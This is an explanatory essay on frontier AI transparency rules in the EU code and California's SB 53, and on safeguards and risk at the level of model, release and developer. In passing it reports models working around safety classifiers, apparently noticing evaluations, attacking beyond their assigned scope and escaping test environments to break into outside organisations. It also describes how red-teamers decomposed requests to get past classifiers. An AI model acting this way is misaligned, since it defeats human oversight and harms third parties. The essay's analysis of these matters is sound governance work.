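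Under the rest of Measure 7.3, the developer describes all its safety mitigations, explains how they withstand deliberate attack, and states their limitations. It identifies the attackers its security measures should stop and shows how those measures would stop them. It also describes its plans for the next six months: the techniques it will use to develop the model further, how later versions may differ, and any new safeguards it intends to add.

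Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes the available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over publishing their findings, as far as confidentiality allows. Including a report doesn't mean the developer endorses it. If an independent evaluator took part, the developer must explain why it chose that evaluator, and if none did, it must show that the code's conditions for doing without one are met.

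Under Measure 7.5, the developer reports anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. This could be a technique that makes it easier to spread training over many sites, or written reasoning that has become harder for people to follow. The second would matter to every company that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

### What California requires of large and small developers

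The transparency report in Senate Bill 53 has two parts. For the first, every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish seven things with a new frontier model: its website address, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use. This information takes little work to write and includes no test results.

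A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model. Any frontier developer may include its report in a larger document, such as a system card.

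| Subject | EU Model Report | SB 53, every frontier developer | SB 53, added by large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Architecture, training, all versions | Release date, languages, types of output | Nothing further |
| Intended use and behaviour | Expected uses and a full specification, with the system prompt | Intended uses and general restrictions | Nothing further |
| Tests | All relevant results, with methods and random samples | Not listed | Summary of assessments and results |
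| Elicitation | Described for each relevant test | Not listed | Not listed |
| Safeguards | All of them, with limitations | Not listed | Only as "other steps" under the framework |
| Outside assessment | The reports themselves, or a justification for having none | Not listed | Extent of third-party involvement |
| Reasons for release | Detailed justification and the conditions that would undo it | Not listed | Not listed |
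| Plans | Next six months | Not listed | Not listed |

The law distinguishes between developers by revenue, although revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers does not have to publish any account of its tests. If Larkfield is a large developer, it must publish a summary of the October results, but it does not have to argue explicitly that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument may still become public, because Larkfield must describe in its framework how it reviews assessments before a release, and must summarise the steps it took to follow the framework.

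### The public version and the regulator's version

Samwald and colleagues require the developer to give the AI Office the full Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The developer can submit the report up to 15 business days after the model reaches the market, but only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape. The developer must also keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years and show them to the office on request.

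The European public may see much less because, as with the framework, the developer publishes only a summary, and only where managing systemic risk requires one. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The developer removes whatever would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

In California, the public document is the main one. The developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the nature of each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The section doesn't require the developer to send the full text to the state. Large developers separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal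 use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Californian officials therefore normally start with the same redacted transparency report as the public, whereas European officials can read material that isn't public.

Some redactions are sensible. Publishing a working jailbreak or a detailed answer about growing a pathogen would help people who want to cause harm, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data and make the test unreliable. Trade secrecy is easier to misuse as a reason for redaction, because almost any detail of a testing method has some commercial value.

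An omission can be harder to detect than a redaction. California's large developers have to provide only summaries, and a summary can leave out an unfavorable result without showing that anything is missing. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi contrasts Google's brief account of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google withheld many of the results, with Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. He found several tests without results in Anthropic's card as well. Requiring developers to list every test they ran, and to mark each withheld result as withheld, would mostly solve this problem.

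### Claude Opus 5.5 and chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with extra biological safeguards. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, gives fuller definitions. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

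At this first step, the reader has to take Anthropic's word that scarce experts are the bottleneck, and the second threshold depends on that claim. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the threshold from significant help to threat actors in general to substitution for scarce human expertise. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and rejects Anthropic's explanation for the change. He also objects that the system card presented the change as a clarification, though the policy itself called it a revision. Under the newer wording, a model that saved a competent weapons team a year of work but could not replace a virologist the team lacked would stay below CB-2.

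Anthropic then reports the tests. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives the CB-2 result by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace a scarce expert. The conclusion about Opus therefore depends heavily on the earlier conclusion about Mythos, which Anthropic said it held with some uncertainty.

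*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders and posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Most of the case rests on sessions in which people tried to get expert-level ideas and guidance out of the model. The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

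The reviewers also doubt that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, brought out the model's best work. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), which would cost about $50 at Fable's prices. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and they recommend showing how the score changes as the model gets more computing power. If the score rises steeply, the model's low score was partly due to its limited resources.

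This matters to the verdict on Opus 5.5. If the testers overstated a weakness in Mythos by giving it too little to work with, the finding that Opus shares the weakness is less reassuring. None of this is evidence about how Anthropic tested Opus, though.

Even a long report can't settle these doubts, because a full transcript of a successful weapons session would be too dangerous to publish. Readers must trust that the experts were well chosen, that they graded consistently, and that the model performed as well as it could. A model that detected a weapons test and performed worse as a result would look less capable than it is. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 often seems to detect when it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

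An outside assessor with access to the private material could answer some of this. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the evaluators who tested the model before release. METR (2026) used five tasks and ten business days of access to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The card's summary cites external testing to support the finding on AI research, but not in its account of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers of the Mythos card found no disclosed third-party assessment of those risks for that model either, and called this highly concerning. They note that SecureBio,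 a biosecurity organisation, has already done similar work on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports.

Because Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, it gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Digital Trends reports that some biology requests go to the older Opus 5 instead. Organisations whose research is hindered by the safeguards can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

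Each part of this arrangement needs its own evidence. The filter has to recognise disguised dangerous requests, the programme has to reject people who falsely claim to qualify, and the older model has to respond safely to the requests the filter redirects. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having passed the thresholds that earlier models passed. These presumably include CB-1, so the protection also depends on Opus 5's own refusals and filters. In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did. Anthropic also states that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that statement concerns the cyber safeguards.

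Anthropic's decision follows logically from the earlier steps. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* gives the company's reasoning that the model's biological and cyber capabilities are comparable to those of Mythos 5.1, so it should have the protections of Fable 5.1. But whether those protections are strong enough is a judgement about how often someone will get past them and how much harm would follow. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations can't identify every potential failure before deployment. The detailed justification that Measure 7.2 requires would be the place to address this, and the AI Office is entitled to read it in full even if the public never does.

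### What to restate and what to leave to other documents

A reader who wants to reconstruct Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 needs several other documents. The biological part refers back to Mythos 5.1 and Fable. The cyber safeguards enforce the policy of Opus 5 and are, according to Anthropic, about as robust as those of Fable 5.1. The overall judgement on misalignment comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August in redacted form. The reader also needs the two frameworks behind these documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic uses the second to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU code.

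References to earlier documents help readers find what is new in a report. If Larkfield copied its whole testing method into every report, a reader would have to compare 80 pages to find the two paragraphs that had changed. The EU code allows developers to refer to reports they have already given to the AI Office. It also allows one report for several models when a reader could not understand the measures for one without the others.

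A reference to another model's safeguards becomes ambiguous when those safeguards change. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. "The same safeguards as Fable 5" therefore describes one set of filters in July and a much narrower set in September. A reader today can guess that Anthropic means the current set, but someone investigating an incident two years from now will want a version number and a date.

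Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large overall improvement. If each of four successive releases scores 10 per cent higher on a test than its predecessor, the developer can fairly call every step modest, yet the fourth release scores 46 per cent higher than the starting model. Developers can avoid this by reporting each model's actual score next to that of the last model that went through a full assessment.

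A developer can safely leave stable background, such as its testing method, governance and general security arrangements, to another document if it cites the exact version. The report should restate whatever the decision depends on: the wording of the threshold, the result, the safeguards in place on the release date, and the reasons. Restating the CB-2 threshold takes one sentence, and without it a reader who remembered the older wording would take "CB-2 not reached" for a stronger assurance than it is.

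### Common forms and room for detail

If every developer filled in the same form, a reader could put Larkfield's October report next to a rival's and see at once what either had left blank. With free-form reports, even a specialist may need days to discover that two companies ran different tests under similar names, or the same test with very different budgets. But a short form might leave out details that can greatly affect a result, such as the million-token limit in the RNA task.

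But a form, like the framework, misses dangers nobody has listed, and developers learn to do well on the tests it contains. Some results also need more than a yes-or-no answer. On a test of running a simulated covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 with no safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it couldn't separate strong models from each other) and because the targets were simulated, not human. That may be right, but simulated targets would make a low, reassuring score just as doubtful. A written explanation lets readers disagree with Anthropic's reasoning, which a form recording only whether the model reached the threshold would have hidden.

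A sensible compromise is for each report to open with a short common section, followed by as much model-specific detail as the developer likes. The common section need not require the same tests. It could give the version tested, the threshold in full, the score, the time and computing power spent on getting the model's best performance, the hours skilled attackers spent trying to break the safeguards, and the person who approved the release. METR's note on Opus 5.5 is a good example for the entry on outside assessment because it discloses the terms and limits of METR's work in a few lines, which any evaluator could do for any model.

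## How the risk of a model differs from the risk of a particular release

A test score in a model report describes what a model can do. Whether the model hurts anyone also depends on who can use it, what filters stand in their way, and how carefully the developer handles it before anyone outside has access. A company can change one of these without changing the others, so it helps to name three levels of risk:

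- Model-level risk comes from what a model can do and tends to do, including any safeguards trained into it, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.
- Release-level risk comes from one way of making the model available: who gets it, by what channel, on what terms and when. A filter on the developer's servers belongs here, because the developer can attach it to one release and leave it off another.
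- Developer-level risk comes from the company's security, internal use of models and governance, whatever it releases.

Any of these risks can be high while the others are low. Larkfield's October model can help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack, so its model-level risk is high. If Larkfield is well run and gives the model only to twenty vetted engineers at an electricity network, the release adds little risk.

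Suppose that Larkfield builds its modest June model into an assistant that reads email and makes payments for 100 million people. The model can't plan a serious attack, but a criminal could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email to trick the assistant into sending money. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), points out that such attacks could do dramatic harm even if the model has no catastrophic abilities of its own.

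They also describe risks that don't come from a model's properties. A foreign state could steal a secret training algorithm and use it to build a powerful model. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or the company could quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. All of this could happen at Larkfield even if it sold only the weak June model.

Model-level risk also varies by domain, so saying that a model is "below the threshold" means little without the domain and the level. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as above its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but below its second. It also treats the model as below its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research. For cyberattacks, Anthropic uses two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but needs human input to complete a large operation.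 A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive techniques. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says it is getting closer to Tier 2.

### Four releases of the same weights

Suppose Larkfield makes its October model available in four ways, with the same weights each time. It starts with internal use by a few hundred employees. Deliberate misuse is unlikely, since Larkfield knows them all. But staff may work with fewer filters than customers do, and the model may have access to the company's code and to the systems that train its successor. An accident could do a lot of damage even with few users. Larkfield can switch the model off in minutes, but it may not notice a flaw that the model has already introduced into its successor.

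Monitoring data give some idea of how likely a model is to misbehave. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These and some rarer problems made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a million completions would include 100 such cases.

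Larkfield then gives the model to 200 organisations that have passed identity checks. It doesn't supervise their staff, and one stolen password could let a criminal in. The filters are also looser, because these customers need the cyber functions. The limited number of accounts restricts the scale of misuse, and Larkfield can trace an attack to an account and close that account, but it can't take back an attack tool that someone has already made with the model.

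With a public interface, Larkfield has to assume that some users will attempt crimes. If one in 10,000 of its 50 million users tries, that is 5,000 people. The likelihood of harm now depends mostly on the classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers. The scale of harm also depends on them, because a jailbreak posted on a forum could work for all 5,000 people at once. Larkfield can still update the classifiers or withdraw the model within hours.

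Publishing the weights removes these controls. People can run the model on their own computers, without Larkfield's classifiers, and can train it further until it stops refusing. Larkfield can't see what they do, limit how many people use the model, or recall the copies. If somebody discovers a dangerous use two years later, every copy will still be capable of it. Publishing the weights of a model with little dangerous capability might be reasonable, and outside researchers would benefit from being able to study it.

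The risk doesn't rise evenly across the four releases. A model that damages its own developer's systems may do more harm in internal use than a well-filtered version does in public. Someone who steals an internal model can also gain the same access that an open release would give them.

### The same model as Fable and as Mythos

Anthropic has sold the same weights under two names since June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that redirect some queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted.

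Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations in its trusted-access programmes.

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A classifier then examines the flagged traffic, and both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead. The classifiers triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them.

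With the safeguards off, the same weights did far better. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, without the browser's sandbox. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports no cyber capability results for Fable 5.1 because it concludes that Fable helps no more with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 did.

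That conclusion depends on the classifiers resisting attempts to bypass them. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It didn't get a complete working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by dividing the task into requests that looked harmless and using a less capable model for the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have achieved comparable results unaided. If so, Fable added little, but the obvious way to check is to give the same testers the same tasks without Fable.

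Anthropic also makes these weights available in more ways than the two names distinguish. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, a product powered by Mythos 5.1 that scans code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. For vetted users with direct access, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards at launch and planned to relax the cyber safeguards later. The system card describes Mythos's safeguards as "more permissive" in one passage and says in another that Mythos has none. A test result for "Mythos" may therefore describe the model without safeguards rather than the version a particular customer receives.

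Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another pair of releases in November, again built on one model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60 per cent and biology blocks about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The lower count can't confirm this, because a classifier blocks less both when it stops fewer innocent requests and when it misses more dangerous ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found that Mythos 5.2 was roughly twice as good as its predecessor at finding weaknesses. The model-level risk has probably gone up, but whether the public release is riskier depends on how well the new classifiers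 withstand attacks.

### What a test without safeguards can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, sometimes with the developer's classifiers switched off to measure what a model can do under conditions like those a capable attacker could create. AISI acknowledges that these conditions don't reflect how the public accesses the model.

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had placed at its Critical cyber level. The test took place before release, in a simulation, without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out attacks outside the scope of its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

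This is evidence of model-level risk. It matters to OpenAI's own staff if they use Astra without the classifiers, and to everyone else if an attacker defeats the classifiers or steals the weights. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such behaviour. But the test was run with the classifiers switched off, so it can't show how well the safeguards work or how often the released product would do the same thing. AISI also notes that Astra may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation, a limitation that would remain with the classifiers on.

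Estimating the risk of a released product requires a separate measurement of its safeguards. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 20 per cent of runs without safeguards, and the safeguards miss 2 per cent of such attempts. Harmful attempts would then get past the safeguards in 0.4 per cent of runs (0.2 × 0.02). If testers measured the 2 per cent miss rate on ordinary attempts, this estimate will be too low for a determined attacker who keeps trying until something works.

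AISI's next major result had similar limits. In December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in which AISI had deliberately left no route for an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

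Several conditions made the task easier. No security team was watching, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. But Help Net Security adds that better software tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could all have improved the results. The success rate therefore doesn't predict how the models would perform on real networks or set an upper limit on what they can do. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

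Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. OpenAI replied, as reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about the release, but it doesn't weaken the finding about the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". OpenAI controls much of that access through the terms of each release.

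A clean result with the safeguards on may understate the risk, because the testers may have missed a technique that gets around them. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. A good model report would give results for the same tasks with the safeguards on and off, so that readers can see how much of the safety depends on them.

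### Harm before a release

Cyber tests of AI agents can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had escaped from one of its internal cyber tests.

The attack on Hugging Face did not require a customer to misuse a product, so even perfect filters on OpenAI's public products would not have prevented it. A careful review before launch would have come too late. The model-level risk was the agents' ability and willingness to attack an outside company, while OpenAI's failure to contain them was a developer-level problem.

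Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of a test. Later that month it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations because a mistake had left an outside testing environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had a similar problem in July. AISI documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol aimed at compromising real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos. Researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours.

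AISI's security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff began reviewing it within minutes. In October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. An evaluator that runs a dangerous model without filters takes on some of the same risk as the developer, so a law that sends models to more outside testers should also set security standards for those testers.

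*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal rules from the American advocacy group ARI, addresses the timing problem by counting internal use as deployment. Safety standards would then apply to covered models no matter where they are used or who uses them. This would have given an inspector a reason to look at OpenAI's test environment before July, though it wouldn't have made the environment secure.

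### How small risks add up

A company can also pass every check on individual releases and still build up a substantial total risk. Suppose a regulator permits any release with less than a 1 per cent chance of causing severe harm, and Larkfield makes ten releases, each with a 0.5 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure such risks so precisely.

All ten releases pass. If their risks are independent, the chance that none causes severe harm is 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 95.1 per cent. The chance that at least one does is:

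1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9 per cent.

That is nearly five times the limit for a single release. But independence means that a failure in one release gives no information about the chance of failure in another, which is rarely true of releases from one company. If Larkfield offers the October model through ten channels with the same classifiers, a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on all of them.

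The effect of a shared flaw depends on how much of the risk it accounts for. In the middle row of this table, each release has a 0.2 per cent chance of failing independently, and a shared flaw has a 0.3 per cent chance of making all ten fail. Each release still has a total risk of about 0.5 per cent.

| Cause of the risk | Chance that at least one release causes severe harm | Chance that all ten do |
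|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 4.9% | Practically zero |
| Separate faults and a shared flaw | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| A shared flaw only | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The average number of harmful releases is about 0.05 in every row. When releases share weights and safeguards, it is less likely that any of them is harmful, but much more likely that all of them are. A regulator that looked only at the first column of percentages would think the shared flaw was an improvement.

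The table also assumes that each release still carries a 0.5 per cent risk when the others are available, which won't always be true. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own assessment, while a person using both could do something that neither makes possible alone. The risk of each release would then be higher than estimated in its separate assessment, and the total for ten releases could exceed 4.9 per cent.

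Releases can share parts that are less obvious than weights. Opus 4.8 answers many of the cyber requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers block, and Anthropic also uses it in its main system for monitoring models after the fact. A serious flaw in Opus 4.8 could therefore weaken both protections at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more worrying case, in which a company uses a misaligned model to build new models or to monitor its own security.

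None of this appears in a report on a single model. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are a better place for it because each covers all the company's models as of a given date, which was 15 July for the August 2026 edition. The problem matters especially for pre-approval because an authority that approves a framework for a year doesn't know how many releases will follow. The authority could require the developer to update an estimate of the combined risk with each new report, or to come back for approval after a fixed number of releases.

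### Regulating the developer rather than the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should mainly target companies. In their example of an "entity-based" rule, a developer would be regulated if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. The regulator would then look at all the company's risky activities, including its security, its internal use of models and its releases.

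One of their reasons is that a threshold based on training compute can miss dangerous models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and the smaller o1-mini came out, which got better results by using more compute on each answer. A training threshold doesn't count that compute. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

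Even measuring training compute is difficult, because a regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to create artificial training data. States could decide differently, so the same model might be regulated in one and not in another. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid these questions, but it would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities.

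Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does. A hosted AI model is more like the financial product, since its safety depends on classifiers and monitoring that the company has to keep running. Published weights are more like the drug, because the developer can do little to change them after release.

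Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right that a company could not easily stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They note that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Few companies could credibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would be conspicuous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that the rule would leave out smaller developers, and they admit that they don't have a very good answer. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, companies well behind the frontier could produce models that help people make biological weapons. They think strict controls on the use and possession of such models might become necessary but would threaten personal liberty, and they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Open weights make the problem worse, because supervising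 the original developer does nothing about the copies that other people already have.

Regulating the developer also doesn't remove the need to test models, since a well-governed company can still train a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. Their scheme could require companies to report major new capabilities at regular intervals and, between those reports, any major decision likely to add substantial risk. This would largely avoid arguments about when a changed model counts as new, which often determines whether a company must publish another report.

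ARI combines the two approaches. Its rules would apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government teams would test the models, which can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing about it. They would also inspect the company, which can reveal that the developer never ran the test. The regulator would regularly review the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but a company that trained a dangerous model for $60 million would still not be subject to the tests or inspections.

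## When a change needs a new report or a new framework

Developers keep changing their models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools, and loosening or tightening the filters. If every change needed a new report, a company that updates its model every two weeks would write 26 a year, and few people would read them. But a single report that was never replaced would soon describe a product that nobody uses. Any general approval also depends on a boundary between changes that need a new report and changes that don't, because the authority has to know which later changes it has already agreed to.

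### Three tests for a changed model

Under the EU code by Samwald and colleagues, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The same change can therefore require an update for one model but not for another. For example, removing a filter undermines the case only if the case relied on that filter.

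The code's examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, for example through post-training (further training after the main run), new tools or more computing power per answer. A change in how people use the model can also count. So can a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, or a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results. If researchers found a better way to draw out a model's cyber abilities, Larkfield might have to update its report on that model even though it hadn't changed the model itself.

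If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid. If the update is needed for another reason, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

The developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will take its place among them within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model. The exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially", so even minor changes count. If Larkfield's monthly updates each add three points to a test score, it may reasonably regard each update as minor, but after six months the score is 18 points higher and a new report is due.

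California's test is much shorter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so they have no definition to follow.

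A large developer's own definition binds it, because a developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Larkfield could promise a new report whenever its model has gained five points on the cyber test since the last full assessment, or whenever new users get access without filters. A promise to publish one after "significant changes" would be much harder to enforce.

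Post-training can also bring a model under the California law, because the law adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train isn't a frontier model. If its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new form of fine-tuning (letting customers train the model further on their own data), releasing weights and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, since a developer would consult it to find out whether a new assessment is necessary. The bill gives a Commerce Department official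 180 days from enactment to set clearer criteria.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

The EU code lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

The reference model can be one that has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and whose report the AI Office has. It can also be one that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

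The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer can't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could reasonably raise the risk materially.

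This rule suits models like Larkfield's cheap June model, for which Larkfield relied on the March results. Larkfield can skip independent external testing for each risk where the model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk, Larkfield can also skip the six-month updates. In either case, it still has to write a Model Report.

The code also seems to stop small gains from adding up across a chain of reference models, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment has arguably not completed it and so can't become a reference itself. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. That is a long time to sell a model that resembles one now thought unsafe, although the general duty to update reports may apply sooner.

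### Five changes in one year

Suppose that Larkfield, a large developer that has signed the EU code, makes five changes in the following year. In February it releases a new base model, trained from scratch and stronger than any it has sold before. In April it gives that model more post-training, which makes it noticeably better at finding software flaws. In June it lets business customers fine-tune the model. In August it removes the cyber classifier for 40 vetted security firms, and in November it publishes the weights.

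| Change | EU code | California SB 53 | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | New Model Report after a full assessment | New transparency report | New transparency report |
| Further post-training | Updated report first, if the gain is material | Depends on Larkfield's framework | Unclear; the examples don't include training |
| Fine-tuning opened | Probably an updated report first | Depends on Larkfield's framework | New report, if the change makes an assessment necessary |
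| Classifier removed for vetted customers | Updated report first, unless the existing one already covers this version | Depends on Larkfield's framework | Probably a new report |
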